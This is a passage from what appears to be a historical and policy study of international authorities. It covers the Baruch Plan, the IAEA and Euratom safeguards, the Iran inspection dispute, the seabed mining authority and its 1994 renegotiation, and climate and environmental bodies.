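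Western experts spent 1947 working out the details of an authority that the Soviet Union was not going to join. The Soviet Union was not alone in objecting to international ownership. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo supplied uranium for the American bombs, and Brazil insisted that countries should own the ore in their ground until it was mined, and the others gave way. The Soviet Union came to accept periodic inspections but never international ownership or management, which it regarded as an unacceptable limit on sovereignty.

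In 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission told the Security Council that it had reached an impasse. At the session that opened in autumn 1951, the General Assembly abolished the commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

### Why the plan failed

Soviet determination to have a bomb was probably enough on its own to defeat the plan. Stalin's crash programme was already seven months old when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report came out. Forty years later, in a remark quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have continued the bomb project. A recollection that old is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the dates and the new reactor. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov took great care over how their position looked at the United Nations, but not that either man thought an agreement was possible or wanted one.

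Gromyko blamed Washington too, saying Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. American documents largely support this. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate the American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says the government would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls because the American army was demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Truman was setting a condition rather than refusing outright, but nobody tried very hard to meet it. Goldschmidt recalls that the commission never studied the transition period in which the United States would hand over its bombs.

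The veto clause seems to me less important than its reputation suggests, and the reasoning is simple enough to set out.

Dropping the clause that removed the veto over punishments would not have settled the two larger disputes, because the Soviet Union also rejected international ownership and wanted atomic weapons banned before controls were in place. A majority vote also could not have done much against a great power, since punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant war, whatever the Charter's voting rules. Canada supported Baruch on the veto but suggested that the commission not spend much time on procedure at that stage. Still, the clause did some damage. The Soviet Union had joined the United Nations a year earlier on the understanding that it would have a veto, so Baruch gave it a respectable reason to refuse.

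No government ever tried the same plan without the clause, so we don't know exactly how much the clause mattered. Each of the other two causes was strong enough that removing the clause would probably not have changed the outcome. The plan won ten votes, including that of the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, but it could achieve little without the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build them next.

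### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

By 1953 the policy of secrecy had failed. Britain had tested a bomb, the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and France was building large reactors to make plutonium. Other countries might set up a nuclear trade from which the United States was excluded by its own laws. President Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December.

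Eisenhower proposed that the advanced countries donate uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would act as a bank, lending the material for peaceful uses and checking only what it had lent. The proposal left out nearly everything that had divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. The agency would not own mines or run reactors, and no country would have to give up its bombs or open its whole territory to inspection.

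The Soviet Union was dismissive at first and wanted all countries to renounce nuclear weapons before anything else. Molotov also objected that the scheme would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Fischer's history of the IAEA quotes the American official Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the matter better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, the best answer Smith's colleagues could offer was that "ways could be found".

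In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It then drafted a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four uranium producers. Without Soviet contributions, the Americans began to prefer a clearing house to the planned bank. The agency would arrange transfers between countries without holding the material, as "a broker rather than a banker" in Goldschmidt's words. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. It did not want the United States to dominate the world's civilian nuclear industry, and staying out would have made that more likely. It faced the choice Gruber describes, in which a strong state goes ahead and the others can no longer preserve the status quo.

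Joining the IAEA committed a country to very little. Fischer notes that a member's only legal obligation was to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept safeguards, the agency's checks on nuclear material, only if it asked for them or took help from the agency. In return it could hope for reactors, fuel, training and advice. People expected a great deal from atomic power at the time. About 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference on its peaceful uses in Geneva in August 1955, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Many governments were thus weighing a small loss of sovereignty against the large benefits they had been led to expect, though the actual benefits turned out to be much smaller.

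#### How India and the Soviet Union changed the Statute

The small burden of safeguards did not fall equally on all countries. At the talks in 1956, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha pointed out that countries with weapons programmes would never need the agency's help and so would never face its inspectors, while poorer countries would face them permanently. Several delegations compared safeguards to colonialism. India wanted to exempt natural uranium from safeguards, and it objected most to draft Article XII.A.5, which let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium produced in a country's reactors and require the country to deposit the surplus with it. Bhabha thought this would give the agency too much control over an economy that ran on nuclear power, even if the agency had helped only at the start.

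The final conference opened in New York in September 1956 with more than eighty countries. Changes to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, and most amendments failed, including Soviet ones to admit Communist China, limit the budget and add guarantees of sovereignty. But on 19 October, the day of the planned vote on Article XII, the Soviet Union sided with India. Goldschmidt, who led the French delegation, feared either deadlock or a narrow American win. He and his Swiss colleague proposed that a country could keep whatever fissile material it considered necessary for its research and for reactors it already had or was building. The Americans asked for 48 hours. Dulles and the Atomic Energy Commission considered the proposal over the weekend, and Canada urged them to accept. The United States accepted, and so did India, which also dropped its proposal that the agency should help only countries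 without military programmes.

The conference then adopted the article unanimously. Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October (Bechhoefer and Stein 1957, *Atoms for Peace*), and it entered into force in July 1957.

India's victory deprived the agency of its power over surplus plutonium, the last remnant of the 1946 plan's control over dangerous material. Bhabha had argued that strict safeguards were an illusion because any nuclear help was potentially military help. India proved his point in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied outside the agency's safeguards.

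The IAEA reserved five seats on its governing board for the members most advanced in atomic technology, who did not have to stand for election. Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the first to hold them. Another rule gave a seat to the most advanced country in each region that had none of those five, which brought in India. The states that could have made the agency pointless by staying out therefore had permanent influence over it, and the present board follows the same principle.

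The 1956 agreement is good evidence that states will accept a body that requires less of them, but other conditions had also changed since the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union now had its own bomb, so an agency that left weapons alone no longer threatened to keep it behind the United States. Stalin had also died, and Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

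### Euratom and ownership on paper

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, and it took effect in January 1958. Article 86 makes special fissile material (plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233) the property of the Community. Taken alone, the article appears to grant the level 6 authority that the Soviet Union had refused eleven years earlier.

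The next few articles remove most of the rights that ownership would normally carry. Whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it. Euratom keeps an account of its value, but any gain or loss belongs to the holder. The Community's ownership also covers only material under Euratom safeguards, which do not extend to material for defence needs. France, which was preparing to build a bomb, therefore gave up nothing that mattered to it. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory.

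Euratom's other powers turned out to matter more. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel. Uranium soon became plentiful, and companies began negotiating their own deals and sending them to the agency for signature. France argued in the 1960s that the supply rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. In the 1990s the agency held up a German utility's purchase of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. It wanted to limit Europe's dependence on one source, and the courts upheld its decision.

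Euratom is plainly supranational in its inspections. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and may enter civilian plants in any member country. The Commission can also penalise a company directly. In 1990 it placed a fuel manufacturer at Lingen in West Germany under outside administration for four months, after the company mistakenly shipped nuclear material to the United States. The IAEA has never had a comparable power over a private firm.

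| | American plan, 1946 | IAEA Statute, 1957 | Euratom treaty, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The authority owns it | Countries keep it | The Community owns it, but holders use it freely |
| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | Countries and companies run them | Countries and companies run them |
| Who faces inspection | Mainly anyone who might mine uranium | Countries that take help or ask for checks | All civilian users in member countries |
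| After a violation | Punishment without a veto | The board reports to the Security Council and can withdraw help | The Commission can penalise the company |
| Existing weapons | Disposal once controls work | No effect | No effect |

Euratom adopted level 6 in law, but in daily practice it works at levels 4 and 5. That is still more authority than the IAEA received, and the six founding countries had unusual reasons to grant it. None had nuclear weapons in 1957, all already belonged to the Coal and Steel Community, and the United States supported them. The Suez crisis of 1956 had also made them worry about imported oil.

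### How safeguards grew

When the IAEA began work, it had the right to inspect but there was almost nothing for it to inspect. Countries that wanted a reactor usually went directly to a superpower. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and the Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. The Soviet Union asked its customers to return their used fuel but did not require safeguards, which made its offers more attractive than the agency's.

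The board adopted its first safeguards rules in January 1961, against opposition from India and the Soviet bloc. They covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which meant research reactors and small experimental ones. Around 1963, the Soviet Union began to support safeguards. It had quarrelled with China, it feared a West German bomb, and it now had as much interest as the United States in limiting the number of nuclear powers. With both superpowers in favour, the board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and to fuel plants by 1968. Meanwhile, the United States handed over to the agency the inspections it had been carrying out under its own agreements. No disaster at a nuclear plant prompted these changes, and the Statute stayed the same.

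The non-proliferation treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, made a much larger difference. Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they had produced themselves. The five recognised nuclear powers did not, though all of them later offered some civilian plants for inspection. The treaty formalised the division Bhabha had complained of in 1956, and India refused to sign it.

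Under the standard NPT agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. They compare the plant's records with their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect promptly if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but for two decades it concentrated on checking that declared material was where it should be.

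#### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months it uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no reason to enter. One of the enrichment methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then given up as inefficient. Few people were looking for it because experts had stopped taking it seriously. The consultants of 1946 had warned of a similar problem, that inspectors would miss a factory built on an unfamiliar principle.

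After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to take the highly enriched fuel from its safeguarded reactors and turn it into a weapon before the inspectors could react. Better accounting might have caught this plan, but it would not have found the plants that Iraq had never declared.

In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. A country that accepts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacturing, including research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of enrichment. Barnard and colleagues had predicted that thorough inspection of a nation's industry would be an "unbearable burden". The protocol comes closer to that kind of inspection than the existing agreements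 do, yet about 140 countries have accepted it.

The protocol is voluntary, however, and took six years to negotiate after a discovery that embarrassed everybody involved. The inspectors' freedom in Iraq came from a military defeat and a united Security Council, and governments were not willing to grant an agency the same freedom in peacetime. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the rules provisionally until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times during disputes with the West.

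### The agency's limits in Iran

Iran is still a member of the NPT and has a binding safeguards agreement. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, starting a 12-day war that the United States joined. The two countries bombed several Iranian nuclear sites.

Inspectors have not been back to those sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026, puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has been unable to verify the stockpile since the June 2025 strikes. It does not know exactly where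 Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Since the war, its inspectors have visited only the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities came under fire in that war too. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and it wants assurance that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), which gives the Iranian side, reports that Iran's ambassador told the board in November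 that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim. At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was a legal obligation.

Both complaints have some force. Iran's obligations do not lapse because another country has attacked it, and a government with something to hide would use the same argument. But inspection requires a country to reveal where its most valuable plants are, and a member of the agency's board has bombed Iranian plants that were under safeguards. The agency has told Iran that inspectors could return at short notice, and has suggested that they do so gradually. It cannot make Iran agree, but it can report the matter to the Security Council, where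 the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to suspend.

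## The seabed authority and its renegotiation

The Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines. Governments abandoned that idea in the 1940s, but twenty years later many of them wanted something similar for the ocean floor. A 1982 treaty created an international mining company, and a second treaty in 1994 removed most of what the mining countries had disliked in the first. Nearly every industrial country then joined, but the United States did not, although it had asked for most of the changes.

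### From Pardo's speech to the parallel system

In a speech on 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to treat the seabed beyond national limits as the "common heritage of mankind". He wanted an agency to run it as trustee and spend the income mainly on poor countries. Mining companies had become interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie several kilometres down and also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo feared that the few countries with the right technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves and perhaps put weapons on it. He thought the agency could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975.

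The official history that the United Nations (2025) prints with the treaties traces the idea to the nineteenth century, but governments had never debated it together before. In December 1970 the General Assembly adopted the principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Governments agreed easily because the declaration did not specify who would be allowed to mine.

That question took up much of the conference that began in 1973. Developing countries wanted the new authority to do all the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it only to issue licences. In 1976 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise in which companies and the authority would mine side by side, and rich countries would help the authority's own company get started. This "parallel system" became the core of Part XI, the seabed chapter of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.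 The United States later rejected the treaty, even though it had proposed this basic design.

Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica. Each member has one vote in its Assembly, and a Council of 36 makes most practical decisions. The Authority would license and inspect private miners (levels 4 and 5), and its mining company, the Enterprise, would run its own mines (level 6). Few governments had to give up anything they already held. The same convention gave coastal states the resources out to 200 nautical miles, including most of the known offshore oil, and the common heritage covered only what remained.

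### One application under the 1982 rules

Under the 1982 text, a company from a member state that wanted to mine nodules in the Pacific would have needed its government's sponsorship. It would also have had to pay $500,000 to have its application processed and promise to accept the Authority's control.

The company had to survey an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its data on both. Within 45 days of getting the data, the Authority would pick one part and reserve it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the company did not know which part it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse than the other. The Enterprise got a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

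A commission of experts would then review the plan and send it to the Council. This stage was fairly safe for the applicant. If the experts recommended approval and a Council member still objected after conciliation, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus, and the company's sponsor had no part in that decision.

The contract did not yet allow commercial production. For that the company needed a separate authorisation, because Part XI limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The limit applied for up to 25 years and was expressed in tonnes of nickel. If N(t) is the trend in world nickel consumption in year t, and seabed production starts in year s, the ceiling is

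C(t) = [N(s−1) − N(s−6)] + 0.6 × [N(t) − N(s−1)]

Seabed miners could therefore supply five years' growth in demand, plus 60% of the growth after that. In a hypothetical case where consumption starts at 700,000 tonnes and grows by 3% a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 126,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes, and no single plan could exceed 46,500, which would have left room for slightly less than two full-sized private mines worldwide.

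If the Enterprise could not buy equally good equipment on the open market, it could also require the company to license its technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". The company could not use equipment owned by a supplier unless the supplier promised in writing to license it to the Enterprise on the same terms. These duties would last until the Enterprise had been producing for ten years.

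The company owed a fee of $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once production began, it owed either that fee or a share of revenue, whichever was greater. Under the simpler of two options, the share was 5% of the value of the metals for ten years and 12% afterwards, so a mine with annual sales of $200 million would pay $10 million a year at first and $24 million later. The other option combined a lower share of revenue with 35% to 70% of mining profits, depending on how profitable the mine was.

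The Enterprise would be exempt from such payments for up to ten years after it began producing. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through loan guarantees, roughly in proportion to their United Nations contributions. Mining companies saw the Enterprise as a competitor with free survey data, a claim on their technology, government money and no royalties. Supporters of Part XI replied that without such help a handful of firms would take the best sites before any poor country could equip a ship, leaving little common heritage to share.

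The most clearly supranational clause governed how the rules could be changed. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference would reconsider the system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every member, including those that had voted against them. Existing contracts were protected.

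### The vote of 1982 and the rival arrangements

The conference had worked by consensus, because a majority of poor countries could otherwise have outvoted the countries with the ships and the money. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, and the convention passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were among the abstainers, while France and Japan voted in favour.

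President Reagan had published his conditions three months earlier. He wanted a treaty that would not discourage mining, would guarantee access to qualified companies, and would give the United States a say that reflected its interests and financial contribution. He also wanted no amendment to bind the United States without the Senate's approval. He objected to forcing companies to transfer their technology and to the possibility that national liberation movements might receive money. In July he announced that the United States would not sign, although he considered the parts on navigation acceptable.

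The negotiators had treated the convention as a single package, so no state could ratify the rules on ships without the rules on mining. Maritime powers were supposed to accept the mining rules in Part XI in exchange for secure passage through straits. This strategy was weak because a state could follow the navigation rules without ratifying the convention. In March 1983 Reagan declared that the United States would do so, treating them as customary law, which can bind states without a treaty. His government expected to get most of the benefits without joining, and other navies had their own good reasons to follow the same rules.

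Meanwhile, the mining states had been preparing an alternative. In 1980 Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as an interim law until an international system was ready. It lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws. In 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on how to settle overlapping claims, and in 1984 eight Western states promised to respect one another's licences. That year NOAA licensed four consortia to explore.

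However, the arrangement was never a complete alternative to the UN system. France and Japan belonged to it but also registered sites with the commission preparing the UN system. Registration gave early investors priority under the convention, and the two governments evidently did not want to rely on one system alone. India and the Soviet Union also registered sites with the commission. None of the four American-licensed consortia ever mined commercially.

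### What the 1994 Agreement changed

In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited governments to informal talks on Part XI. The participants listed nine difficulties, including the cost to members, the Enterprise, voting, technology and production limits. They later dropped one, the environment, because nobody considered it controversial any more. The "boat paper", an unsigned draft by representatives of several rich and poor countries, became the main basis for the final text.

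The negotiators also faced a deadline. The convention received its sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, so it would enter into force a year later regardless of who else joined. Nearly all sixty ratifying states were developing countries. They could have set up the Authority, but it would have lacked most of the companies it was supposed to license and the states expected to provide most of its funding.

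The General Assembly adopted the new agreement on 28 July 1994 with no votes against. Officially it "implements" Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict, and several of its sections provide that old clauses "shall not apply".

| | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council voting | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, but a majority in any of four groups of members can block |
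| Seat suited to the United States | One for the largest consumer of the metals | One for the state with the largest economy in November 1994 |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
| The reserved site | For the Enterprise or developing countries | The company that surveyed it gets first refusal on a joint venture |
| Technology | Company must license it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere | Enterprise buys on the open market, and members promise to cooperate |
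| Production | Nickel ceiling | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Miners' payments | Rates fixed in the treaty, with an annual fee from the start | Rates in line with mining on land, with no annual fee before production |
| Amending the system | Three-quarters of members could overrule the rest after a review conference | The Council must first agree by consensus |

The change to the voting rule probably mattered most. Under the 1982 text, if all 36 Council members voted, ten could block a decision that needed a three-quarters majority. In 1994 the negotiators divided the Council into groups. The big consumers, investors and exporters of the metals each have four seats and vote as separate chambers, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth. Three of the four consumers can now block a decision that the other 33 members support. Rejecting a mining plan that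 the experts have recommended is even harder because it requires two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber.

Amendments still bind all members, including those that oppose them, once three-quarters have ratified. But the Council must first approve them by consensus, and the largest economy is entitled to a seat there. The United States would therefore have had a veto over changes to the system, which was close to what Reagan had asked for. The Authority also cannot take any decision with budgetary effects until a finance committee that includes the five largest contributors has made a recommendation.

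The Enterprise survived only on paper, with the Authority's secretariat carrying out its functions, mostly studying markets and data, until a joint venture makes commercial sense. The Authority kept its licensing role but lost most of its level 6 powers before using them.

The drafters also corrected the entry-into-force rule so that a treaty could no longer take effect without the pivotal states. The 1994 Agreement needed forty states, including at least seven from a list of countries that had already invested in seabed mining, five of them developed. The sixty existing members did not have to ratify again. If they signed under a simplified procedure and did not object within a year, they counted as having consented.

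### Whom the concessions won over

Before the talks ended, Iceland was almost the only industrial country to have ratified. Australia and Germany joined in October 1994, Italy and India in 1995, France, China and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. Today 171 states and the European Union are members.

The simplest explanation is that these states joined because of the concessions. Germany and Britain are the best evidence, since both had refused even to sign in 1982, had objected to the seabed clauses in particular, and joined within three years of the change. India and China fit this explanation less well because neither had shared the Western objections to Part XI. They may have joined because the convention was now in force and its members would choose the first Council and judges.

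Metal prices and the end of the Cold War make the renegotiation harder to interpret. Pérez de Cuéllar gave both as reasons to reopen the talks. Prices had disappointed the companies that explored in the 1970s, and commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century. This made it easier for developing countries to give up the Enterprise's funding in 1994, since nobody expected a share of its profits soon. It also made it easier for industrial countries to join, because their companies had little to lose from regulation while no mining was imminent. The nickel ceiling had also lost much of its purpose.

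The end of the Cold War changed what governments thought the seabed authority should be. In 1982 many developing countries saw Part XI as the start of a fairer world economy, in which public enterprises would break up private monopolies. By 1990 Eastern Europe was giving up state planning and many poorer countries were selling state companies. Even former supporters of the Enterprise found it hard to defend. Russia reserved its position at the end of the talks because the draft left out several Russian proposals, but it ratified less than three years later.

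The case does not isolate the effect of better terms, because the stakes and the prevailing economic ideas changed along with the text. But low prices alone cannot explain the timing, since prices had been low for most of the 1980s and the industrial countries stayed out until the clauses they had complained about were rewritten.

### Why the United States still stayed out

The concessions persuaded at least the part of the American government that had made the objections. President Clinton signed the 1994 Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. George W. Bush and Barack Obama also supported ratification, as did the Navy and the main business lobby. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when the time limit for such membership ran out.

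Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, refused to hold hearings on the convention. The committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they would oppose it, just enough to deny it the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Opponents still disliked the Authority, but many of their complaints concerned things the 1994 Agreement had not changed, such as payments to the Authority from oil wells on the continental shelf beyond 200 miles. Some objected to any international body collecting revenue, so no change to the Council's voting rules would have satisfied them.

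Supporters also had trouble showing what the country was losing. American ships already sailed under the navigation rules, and no American company was ready to mine. Most mining states had come to accept the seabed authority partly because so little was at stake, and for the same reason few senators had much to gain from fighting over it.

### American licences since 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on offshore minerals that directed the Commerce Department to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 Act, including for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The order cited China's growing influence over seabed minerals as one reason. It also called for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing scheme would be feasible, so the idea of sharing remained even in a policy designed to bypass the Authority.

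The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. Two of its other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and the American application included ground that one of them was already exploring. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied that no state, even one that never ratified the convention, may exploit the international seabed outside it. In July 2025 the Council asked its legal experts to look into whether contractors were breaking their obligations.

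The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and that a country cannot lose this freedom through a treaty it never joined. The Authority's supporters answer that almost every other state has accepted the common heritage principle for decades, which makes it customary law. Some lawyers add that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement and so must not defeat its purpose. The American position has some weight, because customary law does not normally bind a state that has objected to a rule from the start. But the United States voted for the 1970 declaration, and it also relies on customary law whenever it claims the convention's navigation rights.

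NOAA's work has moved faster than the Authority's. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another company said NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance". NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such step since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. One plaintiff, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses NOAA in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) of withholding the studies on environmental effects that the public was entitled to see. In November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that The Metals Company expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial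 permit by mid-December.

The government has also opened American waters to deep-sea mining. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported on 20 November that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. These leases also raise environmental objections, but they raise no question about the Authority, because it has no jurisdiction over minerals under national control.

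The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining. It has regulations for exploration and has approved about thirty exploration contracts. In June 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to finish the mining rules once a member asks for them. The deadline passed in July 2023. Under the clause, the Council must then consider applications even without finished rules, but governments disagree about what this obliges them to do. A new target of 2025 passed as well. The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that it delayed the rules again.

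Some of this delay is deliberate. By mid-2025 more than 35 governments wanted a pause or a ban on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do. These governments gain from slow negotiations. A mining company, however, sees a regulator that has missed its own deadlines and a national office willing to decide within months. The opinion article *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticises the United States for letting companies bypass UN protections.

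An American permit may still be worth less than it appears. Article 137 of the convention bars members from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the system. The Metals Company relies on a Swiss-based contractor, Allseas, for its mining ship, and it has planned to process nodules in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are members, so they could make such a permit difficult to use if they chose to apply that article. Japan would have to weigh applying it against its alliance with the United States and its need for metals that do not come from China.

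## Climate and ozone bodies

On 11 March 1989, 24 states signed a declaration in The Hague calling for an international authority over the atmosphere. It is probably the strongest proposal for a climate body that governments have ever signed, but they never created the authority. They settled for a scientific panel and a series of treaties with little power to make a country cut its emissions. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which entered into force in January 1989, demanded much more of its members, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined it.

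### The Hague Declaration

The United Nations' *Declaration of The Hague* (1989) calls for a "new institutional authority" within the United Nations, either a new body or a strengthened existing one. The authority would set standards for protecting the atmosphere and monitor whether countries complied. It could take decisions "even if, on occasion, unanimous agreement has not been achieved", subject to control by the International Court of Justice. Countries that faced an unusually heavy burden would receive compensation.

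This was a supranational body at levels 3 and 4, and perhaps partly at level 5, since the signatories also wanted "appropriate measures" to make countries comply. They did not specify what these measures were, how large the majority had to be, or when it could overrule a government. The declaration was not a treaty. Its signatories promised only to promote its principles and negotiate the legal instruments later, so they gave up very little by agreeing to it.

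The leaders of 15 countries attended and nine other countries sent senior envoys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Power Urged for U.N. to Curb Atmospheric Pollution*. West Germany, France, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil signed. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not, and together they produced about half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

The declaration gives no reason for their absence. France, the Netherlands and Norway had called the conference, and a meeting of willing governments could agree on bolder language than one that included the superpowers. The Soviet Union may not have objected to the idea itself. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had suggested in 1988 turning the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) into a council able to take effective decisions.

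The American position is better documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud* reported that before a conference of about 70 countries at Noordwijk in the Netherlands that November, the Bush administration held that international action was a matter for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, reportedly wanted to go further and discuss a goal for stabilising the atmosphere. After the conference, the White House repeated its support for the IPCC and pointed out that the United States chaired the panel's working group on responses to climate change. The government therefore preferred a body that had no power over it and in which it already held an influential post.

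The *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* acknowledged the "challenging ideas" from The Hague and then turned to the IPCC. On 22 December the General Assembly agreed by consensus to draft a climate convention, as *Global warming ignites Assembly action; Brazil will host 1992 conference* records. Governments then negotiated a treaty among states, and the new authority dropped out of the talks. The 24 signatories could have started the authority by themselves, but they had no way to press the countries responsible for the other half of the world's emissions to join.

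Geoffrey Palmer, who had signed the declaration for New Zealand, was still arguing for something stronger three years later. In *New Ways to Make International Environmental Law* (1992), he called the usual methods of making environmental law "slow, cumbersome, expensive, uncoordinated and uncertain".

### Kennan's agency and the World Environment Organization

The American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency in 1970. A small group of leading industrial and seafaring nations, including communist ones, would run it, and its staff would owe their loyalty to the environment rather than to any government. The agency would begin by collecting information and later set rules for places such as the high seas and the polar regions, where countries had less control to give up.

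Governments chose a weaker body at the 1972 Stockholm conference. *The Stockholm Declaration* (1973) describes the plan for a governing council, a secretariat and a fund, which became the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP is a level 1 and 2 body with some influence over standards, and it depends mostly on voluntary contributions.

From the 1990s, various governments campaigned to replace the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) with a World Environment Organization. Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa made a joint proposal in 1997, and France took up the cause in the 2000s. Most proposals were modest and would have turned UNEP into a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, with a steadier budget and its own legal standing. Critics replied that governments unwilling to fund UNEP would not give it more money just because it had a new name. At the 2012 Rio conference, the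 European Union and the African Union still wanted the upgrade, but the United States and several others did not. The conference opened UNEP's 58-member council to all UN members but left its powers largely unchanged.

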